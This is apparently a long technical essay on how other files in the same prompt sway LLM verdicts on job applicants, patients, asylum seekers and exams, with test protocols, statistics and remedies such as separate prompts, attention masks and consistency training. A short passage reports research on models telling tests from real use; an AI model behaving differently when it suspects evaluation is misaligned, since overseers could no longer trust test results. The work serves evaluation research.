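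*Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) compares an arbitrary model to a judge who decides cases by flipping a coin, and treats the harm as a breach of human rights principles, including procedural justice. The comparison is useful, but a coin toss is a fair way to decide which team kicks off, because neither team has a claim to go first. A defendant has a claim to a verdict based on the evidence. Fairness therefore depends on whether the person had such a claim, as well as on whether chance was involved. A hospital can fairly use a lottery to choose between two applicants with equal scores, but not to decide whether G's application earns a 14 if it has said that everyone who meets that standard will be shortlisted.

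Creel and Hellman could accept part of this because an announced standard is close to a promise, but they doubt that an applicant's reliance on it is usually enough to bind the employer. Their argument is weakest where people get only one chance. A nurse can apply to another hospital, but an asylum seeker can't ask another country's government to reconsider a claim made in this one. The textbook chapter notes that the law often requires governments to have a rational basis for their decisions because people have nowhere else to go.

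How much the arbitrariness matters depends partly on whether it affects the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that most work on this subject documents differences between models' outputs without testing whether they change human decisions. It describes a field experiment in college admissions in which reviewers saw scores from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random. The same design would work for two equally accurate batches. If a manager reads every application in full, a shift from 14 to 13 may do no harm, but if the manager opens only those with 14 or more, the same shift rules the applicant out.

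The other question is who should bear the burden when judgments differ. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) considers models that predict whether prisoners will reoffend. Equally defensible models can give different predictions for the same prisoner, mostly near the decision boundary. The paper argues that the institution, not the prisoner, should bear the burden of these differences, and suggests the same for other punitive decisions. The argument extends easily to benefits that the organisation has the resources to give. If G gets a 14 in some batches and a 13 in others, the hospital could spend an hour interviewing her.

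### Four decisions

In a **pass/fail exam**, independence applies almost in full because the number of passes isn't limited. The teacher may use the class's answers to find an unclear question or copied work, then correct the mark scheme or investigate the copying. If the school wants only the top tenth to get a distinction, it can set that cutoff once it has everyone's marks. Giving borderline students the benefit of the doubt is less clearly right than in the prison example. If the exam qualifies people to give injections, a lenient mistake puts patients at risk, so a human examiner should mark the paper of any student whose result changes when it is marked in a different batch.

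When several nurses apply for one post, the manager has to compare them to make the final choice, but the scores that lead to it needn't be comparative. The manager can have the model score each application by itself against the published requirements, then read the best ones side by side. Bohnet's experiment suggests that reading them together could keep the manager's attention on performance. The manager might also notice something the scoring missed, for example that G's application describes night shifts just as J's does, in a paragraph the model missed. G's score should then go up because of what is in her own file. If two nurses remain equally good, the manager can draw lots without wronging either of them.

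An emergency department nurse has to decide how urgent each patient's condition is and whom the doctor should see next. A patient with chest pain may have to wait because somebody else has stopped breathing, but the chest pain is no less dangerous. If the model lowers the first patient's category from "urgent" to "routine" because of the other patient, staff might not check on the first patient for hours or think to call a second doctor.

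Thomas discusses a similar problem, in which a rescuer can save either one person or five others. He argues that each of the six is owed rescue, whoever else needs it, so somebody will have a valid claim that the rescuer recognises but can't meet. A patient who has to wait has the same kind of claim. Thomas uses the argument to defend a rescuer who saves the one, but leaves open that lifeguards and others with an official role may have to save as many as possible. A hospital is more like the lifeguard, so it can consider everyone when it decides the order of treatment.

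Triage also provides the strongest case for using neighbours as evidence. One patient with a headache and nausea probably has something minor. Four such patients from the same block of flats may have carbon monoxide poisoning. A model that assessed each patient separately would miss this, possibly with fatal results. A person or another program therefore has to look for patterns across all the patients and add the warning to each of the four files. The same warning should go in the file of a fifth resident who arrives an hour later, outside the original batch.

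Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, an asylum officer has to decide whether a person has a well-founded fear of persecution. The answer doesn't depend on how many other applicants have one or how much worse their stories are, so an applicant who was beaten once shouldn't be refused because the next file describes torture. Mistakes can also do great harm, and the applicant usually can't try again elsewhere, so the case against arbitrary influence is stronger here than for the nursing post.

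Other applicants' files may still contain relevant evidence. If five applicants from one town independently describe the same raid, each account makes the others more credible. If the five accounts use the same unusual phrases, somebody may have coached the applicants, or an interpreter may have translated all the accounts the same way. An officer who relies on such evidence should put it in the applicant's file, without exposing the other applicants, and let the applicant respond. When the evidence affects the verdict only because the files were in the same prompt, the applicant doesn't know it exists and can't dispute it.

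Two sisters who fled together may also receive different asylum decisions on the same facts. Comparing the decisions after both are made would reveal this, and the officer should then look at both files again. If the facts meet the standard, both sisters are owed asylum, even though refusing both would also be consistent.

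## How to test whether neighbours affect a verdict

A hospital or school can test whether its model scores files independently by having it judge the same files several times, changing only their neighbours or arrangement, and counting how many verdicts change. It needs to run this test on its own model and files because the published rates of changed verdicts come mostly from small open models that judged comments and short answers.

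### The protocol

Real files from a past round work best, because they contain a realistic mix of people and nobody's job depends on the result. The model, instructions, batch size, output format and temperature (how randomly the model picks its words) should match daily use. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, partly because doing so changes the behaviour being tested.

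Suppose the hospital has 400 applications and normally puts 20 in a prompt. The tester then takes these steps:

1. Judge each file alone.
2. Divide the files at random into 20 batches of 20 and judge them. Divide all 400 at random again and judge the new batches.
3. Go back to the first division, shuffle the files within each batch, and judge them again.
4. Go back to the first division again, keep each file in its slot and replace its neighbours. The tester can move every file in slot 1 forward by one batch, every file in slot 2 forward by two, and so on, returning to the first batch after the last. Nobody then shares a batch with a former neighbour.
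5. Pick some files close to the threshold. Judge them after strong files in one batch and after weak files in another, in the same slots.
6. Add a second copy of a file to its batch, several places away from the first.

Steps 1 to 4 take 480 prompts. Each file needs a random code as its label, because a number based on its position would change whenever the file moved.

| Comparison | What differs |
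|---|---|
| Alone, against in a batch | Whether there are neighbours, and the prompt's format |
| First random division, against second | Slot, order and membership |
| First division, against shuffled batches | Slot and order |
| First division, against same slot with new neighbours | Order and membership |
| After strong files, against after weak ones | The neighbours' quality, and the verdicts on them |
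| First copy, against second copy | Slot, order and the verdicts already written |

New neighbours always come in a new order, so no step changes membership alone. As Xie and Alanwar did, the tester can estimate the effect of membership by subtracting the flip rate for shuffled batches from the rate for a new division, or the effect of slot by subtracting the rate in step 4 instead.

Step 5 shows the direction of the effect. Repeating it with the borderline file first in the batch separates the effect of the neighbours' applications from the effect of their verdicts.

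An employer without enough clearly strong and weak files can write some. Chen and Xiao (2026) did this for 17 occupations in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, using a US government-backed database of the skills and tasks each job involves. For each occupation they invented two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates, who differed in skills, experience and achievements. A batch of 20 would need many more than these six.

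If the duplicate in step 6 gets a different score from the original in the same reply, that result is the easiest to explain to a head teacher or a ward manager. But a single difference could be chance, so the tester should try many files. Equal scores are only weak evidence of independence, because the model may match the copy to the original and repeat its first verdict.

### Baselines

Some verdicts change even when the neighbours stay the same. To find out how many, the tester judges the first division three more times, once with identical prompts, once with new labels, and once with reworded instructions that keep the same meaning. Every file keeps its slot and neighbours in all three runs.

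Repeating identical prompts is necessary even at temperature 0, where the model always chooses the most probable word. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that commercial services can still give different answers to the same question. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had models compare chatbot answers ten times at this setting. The share of verdicts that changed between runs ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to nearly 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two small OpenAI models had flip rates of 13–14% at temperature 1, and 2.8% and 7.9% at temperature 0.

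Results for exam answers vary as much. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models each marked 15 answers from the Thai bar exam three times at temperature 0. Claude Opus 4.6 gave almost identical marks each time, but GPT-5.4 Pro didn't. A school therefore can't use one model's variation between runs as the baseline for another. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs.

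New labels and rewordings are a stricter baseline. If they change as many verdicts as new neighbours do, the model's judgments are fragile in general, and the neighbours may be no worse than any other small change to the prompt. Xie and Alanwar therefore subtract the largest baseline from the flip rate:

excess = flip rate with new neighbours − flip rate in the baseline

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) use a similar measure in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* to test how irrelevant details, such as fake citations, affect models that compare two answers. They point out that the measure can slightly understate an effect, because a random change sometimes cancels a real one. Suppose new neighbours alone would change 10% of decisions and noise alone would change 5%, independently of each other. Both changes happen in 0.5% of files, where they cancel out. The flip rate is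 then 14%, so the excess over noise is 9 points instead of 10.

The tester should also decide in advance how large an effect matters. Lukassen and colleagues report a bias only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the excess lies above 5 percentage points. In a pool of 400 applicants, that is 20 people, so a hospital might reasonably set a lower threshold.

A low flip rate can hide a large change in the shortlist when few applicants are selected. If the model shortlists 40 of the 400 applicants under each division but only 30 appear on both lists, 20 decisions have changed. The flip rate is only 5%, but a quarter of the shortlist is different. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) therefore measure how much the selected sets overlap in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*. They tested five models that were trained to score search passages and ranked them almost equally well. When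 they reordered the passages, the sets each model selected overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84, where 1 means identical sets.

### Which verdict is right

These tests don't require knowing the correct verdicts, because they compare verdicts on the same file. If G gets a 15 in one batch and a 13 in another, something other than her application changed her score, though the test can't show which score she deserves.

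A changed verdict may correct a mistake, as Chen and Xiao note about their results. They reworded résumés without changing the qualifications and counted how often this changed which of two candidates scored higher. A simple keyword search changed its ranking in only 4% of comparisons, but when one candidate was clearly stronger, it scored that candidate higher only 49% of the time. The language model Llama 3.1 8B changed its ranking in 30% of comparisons, but it scored the clearly stronger candidate higher 78% of the time.

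The verdict on a file judged alone may also be wrong. Xie and Alanwar adjusted the thresholds so that single and batched judging gave the same number of yeses. They found that single verdicts differed from the majority verdict across 13 random batches about as often as verdicts from another batch did.

To find out which method is more accurate, human assessors can judge the files whose decisions changed, without seeing the model's decisions. They can skip the other files, because an unchanged decision is either right under both methods or wrong under both. Suppose 44 of the 400 decisions differ between single and batched judging, and the assessors agree with the batched decision on 25 and the single decision on 19. Batching is then more accurate by 6/400, or 1.5 percentage points.

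This assumes the human verdicts are correct, which they may not be. According to *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, auditors lack a large set of résumés whose true ranking is known and that weren't in the models' training data.

### Measuring the direction of the effect

A flip rate doesn't show whether strong neighbours help or hurt. For that, the tester needs scores from at least two batches per person and can fit

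score = person effect + b × mean quality of neighbours

The person effect is constant for each applicant, so the formula compares G's scores only with each other. A negative b means better neighbours lower her score (contrast), and a positive b means they raise it (assimilation). Suppose G scores 15 when her neighbours average 11 and 14 when they average 13. For her, b is (14 − 15)/(13 − 11) = −0.5.

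The neighbours' quality has to be measured separately, for example by human marks or by the scores they got alone. Otherwise, a prompt that happened to raise everyone's scores would raise G's and her neighbours' together, which would look like assimilation.

Leaving out the person effect creates the opposite problem. G can't be her own neighbour, so if she is better than average, her possible neighbours, the other 399 applicants, are on average slightly worse than the whole pool. With 400 people in random batches of 20, even an independent grader would show a slope of about −19/399, or −0.05.

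Small tests can also be biased towards finding contrast. *Estimation and Inference for Peer Effects under Conditional Random Assignment* (2026) simulated groups whose members had no effect on one another. With 20 groups, the average estimated effect was −0.05 in one design and −0.10 in another, and a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them 7–9% of the time. With 400 groups, the bias almost disappeared.

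Random batches are a poor way to estimate b because their average quality varies little. If applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the average score of 19 neighbours has a standard deviation of only about 0.7. With b at −0.3, a typical difference in neighbours would change G's score by 0.2 points. Deliberately strong and weak batches, averaging 16 and 10, would change it by 1.8 points, which is much easier to detect.

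The same method can test the effect of the neighbours' race or gender:

score = person effect + b × mean quality of neighbours + c × share of neighbours from the group

Here c is the change in G's score if all her neighbours belong to the group instead of none. This effect is worth testing separately because Kessler and colleagues found that employers rated a résumé lower when it followed a white man's. The tester can change only the names on the neighbours' applications, to hold quality constant. The tester should also estimate c separately for men and women, since the neighbours' gender might raise scores for one and lower them for the other.

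If the tester assigns the names at random, a randomisation test can show whether c is larger than chance would produce. Basse, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Randomization tests for peer effects in group formation experiments*, developed such tests for questions like whether students get better grades with academically stronger roommates. The method compares the actual result with the results that other random assignments would have given if the neighbours had no effect. It doesn't require the formula for the scores to be correct.

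### Files that share a prompt

Four hundred applications in 20 prompts don't provide 400 independent observations. If one strong application makes the model stricter, several others in that batch may be rejected because of it. Statisticians call such a batch a cluster. Treating its members as independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

The usual correction is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as

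design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

where n is the average number of files in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. The standard error grows by the square root of this number. With 20 files per prompt and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the standard error is 1.4 times as large.

Even a small correlation within clusters matters when the clusters are large. Temkit had 8,387 bias scores from 63 items, about 133 per item, and scores on the same item had a correlation of 0.066. By Temkit's calculation, they carried as much information as about 870 independent scores. On one reading test for language models, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

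In the hospital's test, each file belongs to one prompt in the first division and another in the second, so the clusters overlap. Xie and Alanwar's main intervals account for only part of this overlap. When they allowed for both sets of prompts in estimating the effect of membership, the standard error changed by between −10% and +19%. Hida and colleagues treated papers as independent, although batches of 20 shared a prompt, and warn that this may understate their uncertainty.

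A bootstrap can handle clusters by drawing whole batches instead of single files. The computer draws 20 batches at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, then recalculates the excess. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, includes this method.

Twenty batches are still rather few. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for the standard correction, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that standard intervals can fail on small samples even after that correction. Dividing a class of thirty into batches of ten gives only three prompts, so a teacher would need many random divisions to learn much.

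### An invented example with 400 applications

In an invented example, a hospital judges 400 applications in batches of 20, using two random divisions. Between the two divisions, 44 decisions differ, a flip rate of 11%. When the hospital renames the labels in the first division, 16 decisions change, a flip rate of 4%. The excess is 7 percentage points, or 28 people.

To get a rough interval, give each file a 1 if only the new neighbours changed its decision, a −1 if only the new labels did, and a 0 otherwise. The average is the excess, 0.07. The interval is widest if no file changed in both comparisons, which leaves 60 files with a 1 or a −1. In that case, the standard error is

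√((60/400 − 0.07²)/400) = 0.019

or 1.9 points. Treating the files as independent would give an interval of about 3.3 to 10.7 points. With a ρ of 0.05, the standard error rises to 2.7 points. For 20 clusters, the usual multiplier of 1.96 should also rise to 2.09. The interval is then 7 ± 5.6, or about 1 to 13 points.

The hospital has fairly good evidence that neighbours affect decisions, but not that they change at least 5 in 100. If the true excess is 7 points, the hospital would need roughly 2,700 applications to get an interval that excludes 5. Randomly dividing the same 400 applications more times would also help, but less than adding new applicants, because the people would be the same.

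The average doesn't show how unevenly the effect is spread across applicants. Suppose 100 applicants scored within a point of the threshold when the model judged them alone, and they account for 36 of the 44 verdicts that flipped between divisions and 12 of the 16 that flipped under new labels.

| Applicants | Flips between divisions | Flips under new labels | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 near the threshold | 36 | 12 | 24 points |
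| 300 others | 8 | 4 | 1.3 points |

Among the 100 applicants near the threshold, the new neighbours changed 24 decisions beyond the baseline. The number of people whose decision could depend on the batch is larger, because even someone who gets a yes in half of all batches has only a 50% chance of getting different decisions in two of them. The 24 extra changes therefore suggest that the batch matters for at least 48 of these applicants.

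### What these tests can miss

The protocol puts all the files in one prompt, so it may not predict what happens when a manager pastes them into a chat one by one. Temkit's comparison suits that case. It tests fresh chats against chats whose earlier verdicts were mostly yes, mostly no or evenly split, with ten runs of each. To separate the effect of the earlier verdicts from that of the applications, the tester also needs chats that contain the same applications without verdicts.

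**Agent memory.** An agent may carry notes on earlier applicants into a fresh conversation. In *Memory Contagion*, agents whose evaluator preferred long answers stored those answers in memory. A later agent that retrieved them also wrote longer answers, although its own evaluator had no such preference. The bias was detectable when only 20% of the memories carried it. A tester should therefore run the protocol once with an empty memory and once with a copy of the memory in daily use. The tester must also restore the memory to its starting state before each run, or notes from the first division could influence the second.

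**Written reasons.** G might score 15 in every batch even though the explanation in one batch calls her "less experienced than the other applicants". Her score passes the test, but a manager who reads that sentence may still rank her lower. The tester can search the explanations for other applicants' names and comparative words, and ask somebody who has only G's file to check each claim. The neighbours may still have influenced an explanation that doesn't mention them.

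Models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use, and the models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Because the models were asked directly, this doesn't show whether they consider the question unprompted while scoring applications. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested, but still calls test recognition the blind spot of any behavioural test.

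Duplicate files and batches full of outstanding applicants are probably the parts of the protocol that are easiest to recognise as a test. Real files split at random look like ordinary work, and nothing in any one prompt shows that someone will compare its verdicts with those from another.

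## Separating people by prompt design and attention masks

If a test shows that the other people in a prompt change too many verdicts, rewording the prompt is the easiest remedy. The other remedies require more model calls or control over the model itself, and several remove only part of the influence. Giving each person a separate prompt removes all of it and takes less compute than it seems to.

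### Instructions and rubrics

Telling a model to ignore something sometimes works. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' tests, a warning to disregard earlier results helped GPT-4.1 resist wrong labels. Without the warning, the new score on the summary task rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier score. The warning removed that link but not the overall drop in scores. Asking the model to work through the rubric one criterion at a time increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points and used 18% more tokens per call. This was one model scoring one text, and the earlier score was for that same text, not a neighbouring one.

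Every version of that prompt included a fixed rubric, so a rubric doesn't prevent the shift by itself. Xie and Alanwar's prompts also defined each level of the scale, and the one for short answers told the model to grade each answer on its own. When they reworded the instructions, new batches still changed 6–21% of decisions on comments and short answers. In their earlier test on Chinese comments, quoting the target comment inside the question didn't remove the effect either. None of these experiments compared the same batches with and without a rubric, so a rubric may still help somewhat. But an instruction only adds text to the context window, so the other nine applications are still visible to the model and can still affect its judgment.

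### Mixing likely passes and fails

If a run of rejections affects the next verdict, mixing likely passes with likely fails might help. Temkit tested this on three small models, which judged all 21 items on a subject in one conversation. One order put the clearly good items first, then the borderline ones, then the clearly bad ones, while the other interleaved good and bad items.

In the sorted order, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% at the start to 100% by position 14, while the mixed order showed no trend. Temkit concludes that sorting makes a model drift and mixing prevents it. But a model that judged each item independently would produce both patterns, because the items get worse through the sorted list but not through the mixed one.

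A comparison with fresh conversations is more informative, and it doesn't favour mixing. The average shift was −0.46 standard deviations in the mixed order and −0.07 in the sorted one. The sorted average was indistinguishable from zero, though opposite shifts could have cancelled out. In Temkit's main experiment, too, an evenly split history moved the models' answers almost as much as a mostly negative one.

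Mixing also requires the manager to guess who will pass before the model has judged anyone. A random order needs no guess and makes long runs less likely, but the other applicants are still in the conversation.

Temkit suggests that people who can't run fresh conversations for every item should use them only for items where the model's confidence is low. But the model's confidence about an item may depend on the rest of the batch. To measure it without that influence, the manager has to run the application alone, which already produces an independent verdict.

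### Voting over orders and over batches

A remedy that takes more computation is to judge the same batch in several random orders and give each person the majority verdict. Xie and Alanwar did this for two random divisions of the items into batches, judging every batch in nine orders. They counted how many decisions still differed between the two divisions, as a share of those that differed without voting. They also used their threshold model to predict what share would remain if it made no difference which neighbours an item had.

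| Orders in the vote | Flips left | Flips left if membership had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71–76% | – |
| 5 | 60–69% | 54–58% |
| 9 | 52–60% | 42–45% |

Running nine orders takes nine times as much computation and still leaves more than half of the flips. One reason is that reordering a batch doesn't change who is in it, so if J is in G's batch, J is there in all nine orders. The model predicts that even an unlimited number of orders would leave 4.5–8.9% of items with different decisions in the two divisions.

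The last column shows that membership is the smaller part of the problem. Averaging over nine orders divides the variance from order and slot by nine, but the number of flips falls only with the square root of that variance, so about a third of them would remain even if membership didn't matter. A majority vote does worse than an average because it ignores how far each score is from the threshold. Suppose G scores 14 in five orders and 9 in the other four. She passes by five votes to four, although her average is 11.8. If one of the 14s becomes a 13, she fails the vote, while her average falls by 0.1.

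Another way to handle order, which takes much less computation, is to sort the files by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. *DeciForm* (Tian, Yin et al., 2026) tested this on two models that choose from a list of answers, such as possible topics for a news article. Reordering the answers changed 13.4% of one model's choices and 12.4% of the other's, but none when the software sorted the list first. However, sorting only ensures that the same set of applicants always appears in the same order. J's file can still affect G's score, and a late applicant whose name comes first alphabetically moves everyone else down a slot.

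Voting over different batches also averages out the effect of which items share a batch, but it doesn't restore the verdicts that items get alone. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, majority verdicts from fifteen batches differed from the verdicts items got alone in 8.4–17.8% of cases, compared with 10.9–19.8% for a single batch, so the extra batches removed only about a fifth of the disagreement.

More votes can't remove the remaining disagreement between batched and single-item verdicts, because voting settles on the verdict the model usually gives in a batch. Suppose G passes when the model judges her alone but in only 30% of batches. The model then rejects her 70% of the time with one batch and 95% of the time with a majority vote over fifteen. Some of the disagreement arises because models are stricter or more lenient overall in batches, but when Xie and Alanwar adjusted the threshold so that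 batches passed as many items as single-item grading, 7.9–13.5% of decisions still differed.

### One person per prompt

If each prompt contains the instructions and one application, G's verdict can't depend on the other applications. Repeating the instructions in every prompt adds cost, but prompt caching removes most of it. A model that reads from left to right processes the instructions the same way whatever application comes next, so the provider can save the result and charge less for reusing it. The cache holds only the processed instructions, so it carries no information from one applicant to another.

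The table gives the input cost per person, in full-price tokens, when the instructions are S = 2,000 tokens long, each file is L = 500 tokens long, a batch contains k = 25 files, and cached text costs c = 0.1 times the normal input price.

| Method | Formula | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, no cache | S + L | 2,500 |
| Single prompt, cached instructions | cS + L | 700 |
| Batch, no cache | S/k + L | 580 |
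| Batch, cached instructions | cS/k + L | 508 |

Caching cuts the cost of separate prompts from more than four times that of ordinary batches to 21% above it. With caching, separate prompts also cost far less than voting, which would take 8,700 tokens per person if each file were put in fifteen batches. The formulas leave out the model's replies and the one-time cost of writing the cache.

Separate prompts with cached instructions cost (c − 1/k)S more per person than uncached batches of k people, where S is the length of the instructions in tokens and c is the price of a cached token as a fraction of the full price. Separate prompts are therefore cheaper when c is below 1/k. At c = 0.1, the two methods cost the same for batches of ten, such as the hospital's ten nursing applications of 1,500 tokens each. With 2,000 tokens of instructions, each method costs as much as 17,000 full-price tokens,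 but separate prompts cost as much as 18,800 if the instructions are charged at full price in the first prompt.

On 29 September 2026, Xie and Alanwar found that Anthropic charged at most a tenth of the normal price for cached text, as did OpenAI for GPT-5.6 and later models. The shared text had to be at least 512 to 4,096 tokens long to be cached, depending on the model, so 2,000 tokens of instructions would be too short for some models. An organisation that runs its own model can reuse text of any length with almost no extra computation. It would then process about 500 tokens per person, which is fewer than in the uncached batch.

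The saving depends on putting the text common to all applicants, including the request for a score, before each applicant's file. Xie and Alanwar's prompts put the request last, so they would need reordering. Fresh conversations lose the caching of the earlier conversation but can keep it for the instructions, although Temkit writes that they give up prompt caching.

A verdict from a separate prompt can still be wrong, and it can still change with the wording of the instructions. Rewording them changed 3–8% of the smaller models' decisions on comments and short answers judged one per prompt.

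### How a block attention mask works

A mask can isolate people inside a single prompt. Attention is the step in which a model, while processing one token, draws on information from other tokens, and the mask determines which ones it may use. A block attention mask divides the prompt into sections and cuts the links between them. For three applicants, it looks like this:

| Text being processed | Instructions | A's file and verdict | B's file and verdict | C's file and verdict |
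|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Yes | No | No | No |
| A's file and verdict | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B's file and verdict | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C's file and verdict | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Even where the entry is "Yes", the model can use only earlier text, so A's file can't draw on A's verdict. The model also has to number the tokens in each file from the same starting point. If the instructions take up positions 1 to 2,000, every file starts at 2,001. The calculation for each applicant is then the same as in a separate prompt, apart from rounding, so an ordinary left-to-right model shouldn't need retraining to use such a mask. But whoever applies the mask has to control the software that runs the model. A hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet normally doesn't have that control, but it can get the same isolation by using separate prompts.

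Blocking the direct links between files isn't enough. Let M(u, v) be 1 if text u can draw on text v, and 0 otherwise. A model applies attention in many layers, so information can travel from v to u in two steps if there is some text w for which

M(u, w) = M(w, v) = 1.

Setting M(B, A) to 0 therefore protects B only if every indirect route from A is closed too. A partial mask can leave several open:

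- *Verdicts.* If B's verdict can draw on A's verdict, A's file affects B through it.
- *Shared text.* Some models read in both directions, so the instructions can absorb information from A's file and pass it to B. Tian and colleagues block this at every layer. A left-to-right model has the same leak if the request for scores comes after the files, because the request can draw on all of them.
- *Position numbers.* With ordinary numbering and files of 500 tokens, A starts at position 2,001 and B at 2,501. If A had written a longer application, B would start later.
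- *Labels.* Calling somebody "applicant 7" tells the model their slot.

Position numbers have a measurable effect. In *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention*, Amit (2026) trained models to choose among listed options, such as where a robot should move next. Reordering the options changed 8.3% of the choices made by the small model Gemma 3 1B. Isolating the options but keeping the ordinary position numbers reduced this to 3.8%, and also restarting the numbers for each option reduced it to 0.1%.

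Restarting the position numbers without isolating the options was worse than doing nothing, raising the rate to 12.2% and cutting accuracy from 84.4% to 79.6%. An example in *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) suggests why. Suppose that in one prompt a person finds Paris great and London awful, and in another the reverse. If the statements about the two cities use the same position numbers, and every token can attend to every other, the model can't distinguish the prompts because nothing shows which adjective belongs to which city. With applicants' files, that would be a binding error. Amit's model processed text only from left to right, so it still had some clues about the order, but probably weaker ones.

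### What isolation costs in accuracy

Amit's full design isolates the options from one another. Each pair in the table gives the result for ordinary attention first, then for this design. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy on unfamiliar data | Choices changed by reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 84.4 → 84.7 | 80.4 → 80.7 | 8.3 → 0.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 81.8 → 85.0 | 75.1 → 74.4 | 18.2 → 1.2 |
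| Qwen3 4B | 91.1 → 92.2 | 83.4 → 83.8 | 7.2 → 0.7 |

Isolation reduced accuracy by at most 0.7 points in these tests. On unfamiliar data, however, the isolated models gave somewhat worse probabilities to the correct options in all three cases. Amit trained each version only once, so some of the small differences may be due to chance. Ordinary attention also did better on some kinds of decision, including some with many options, where comparing the options directly may help.

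Amit's options still meet at the last step. The model gives option i a score z_i without seeing the others, then converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j)

where the sum covers every option. If G scores 2 and two other applicants score 0, G's probability is 79%. If J replaces one of them and scores 3, G's probability falls to 26%, although her own score is still 2. This is right for filling one post. For a fixed pass mark, the hospital should apply the threshold to z_i, which doesn't depend on the other applicants.

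Egressy and Stühmer's Set-LLM removes only the effect of order. Swapping the order of two applicants can't change the model's answer, but replacing a weak applicant with J can, because the answer draws on all the options even though the options can't draw on one another. That suits the multiple-choice questions they used, where the task is to pick the best option, but it wouldn't give G an independent score.

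Set-LLM also lost little or no accuracy. Egressy and Stühmer adapted five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on four sets of multiple-choice questions. With the options in random order, the adapted models beat the ordinary ones in 18 of 20 comparisons. In one of the other two, Gemma 7B fell from 85.5% to 84.9%. When the researchers chose the worst order for each question, the adapted models won all 20. On one set, the worst order cut the ordinary Gemma 2B's accuracy from 55% to 24%, while the adapted version scored 58% in every order.

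Set-LLM changes how the model reads the whole prompt, so the model needs retraining. It also needs 32-bit arithmetic, which is slower but more precise than usual, because rounding could otherwise make the output depend on order again. Rounding may also explain why Amit's rates aren't exactly zero.

Neither study used files about people, and both measured accuracy at choosing among options, so they don't show how accurately isolated models score people against a standard.

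### Many files in a chat or an agent

These experiments didn't test an agent that receives a folder of applications and decides for itself how to read them. Temkit's advice for decisions with serious consequences, such as hiring, is a fresh context for each item. An agent could apply it in four steps:

1. **Fix the instructions.** They include the requirements, the threshold and any comparison figures. If the manager changes them later, the agent scores everyone again.
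2. **Open a fresh context for each file.** It contains the instructions and that file, without notes from memory, scores from an earlier application or the person's place in the queue.
3. **Record every score.** A program saves the score and the reasons in a table before any step that reads two files together.
4. **Compare in a separate step.** The agent says that it is now ranking people or looking for duplicates, and leaves the recorded scores as they are.

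The second step is easy to get wrong. Suppose a coordinating agent reads all ten applications, summarises each one, and sends the summaries to fresh contexts for scoring. Its summary of G may call her experience "limited" because the agent has just read J's application. The fresh context should get G's original application. A program should copy the scores into the table, because an agent that retypes them with all ten files in view could adjust them.

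In an ordinary chat, asking the model to forget earlier applicants adds an instruction but leaves their files in the context. The manager should start a new chat for each applicant and turn off any memory that carries over between chats. If the manager has already pasted in all ten applications, a model that can open separate contexts should assess each application in its own context. A model that can't should say that its score for each applicant may depend on the others.

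When the comparison begins, the agent can sort the recorded scores and put the closest applications side by side. An ordinary program can find identical essays, but a person should check the less obvious matches. If the comparison shows that the model overlooked something in G's application, the agent should note the passage and have her file scored again in a fresh context, with the note attached. The table should keep both scores and the reason for the change, so that anyone checking it can find the passage.

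## Training models to give independent verdicts

Separate prompts keep people's files apart, but files can still end up in one context, for example when a manager pastes applications into a chat one after another. A developer can prepare a model for this with consistency training, which *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) defines as training a model to behave similarly across a set of related inputs. For the nursing post, the developer would show the model G's application in several different batches, compare her scores, and adjust the model's parameters to make those scores more similar.

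*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) describes an early version of this training, which taught GPT-3.5 to ignore hints. The researchers had the model answer multiple-choice questions, then added a user's suggestion that a randomly chosen option was right and trained the model to give its original answer anyway. A wrong suggestion raised the share of answers that matched it by 23 percentage points before training and by 3 points afterward, even on new kinds of question. Across eight other biases that the training didn't include, the average effect fell from 43 to 27 points.

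The training barely reduced the effect of answer order. When the model had to say which of two answers was better, swapping them changed its choice in 51% of cases before training and 49% afterwards. Chua and colleagues suspect this is because the prompt contains no biasing text that the model could learn to ignore. A batch of applications poses a similar problem, since a model that has to score every applicant can't learn to ignore the others in G's batch altogether.

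### Penalising differences between orders

Frohmann and colleagues trained models directly to reduce the effect of passage order. The models score search passages for relevance, 20 to a prompt. Each prompt ends with a form that has one slot per passage, and the software reads the probability the model gives each grade from 0 to 3 in each slot. A passage's score is its probability-weighted average grade divided by 3.

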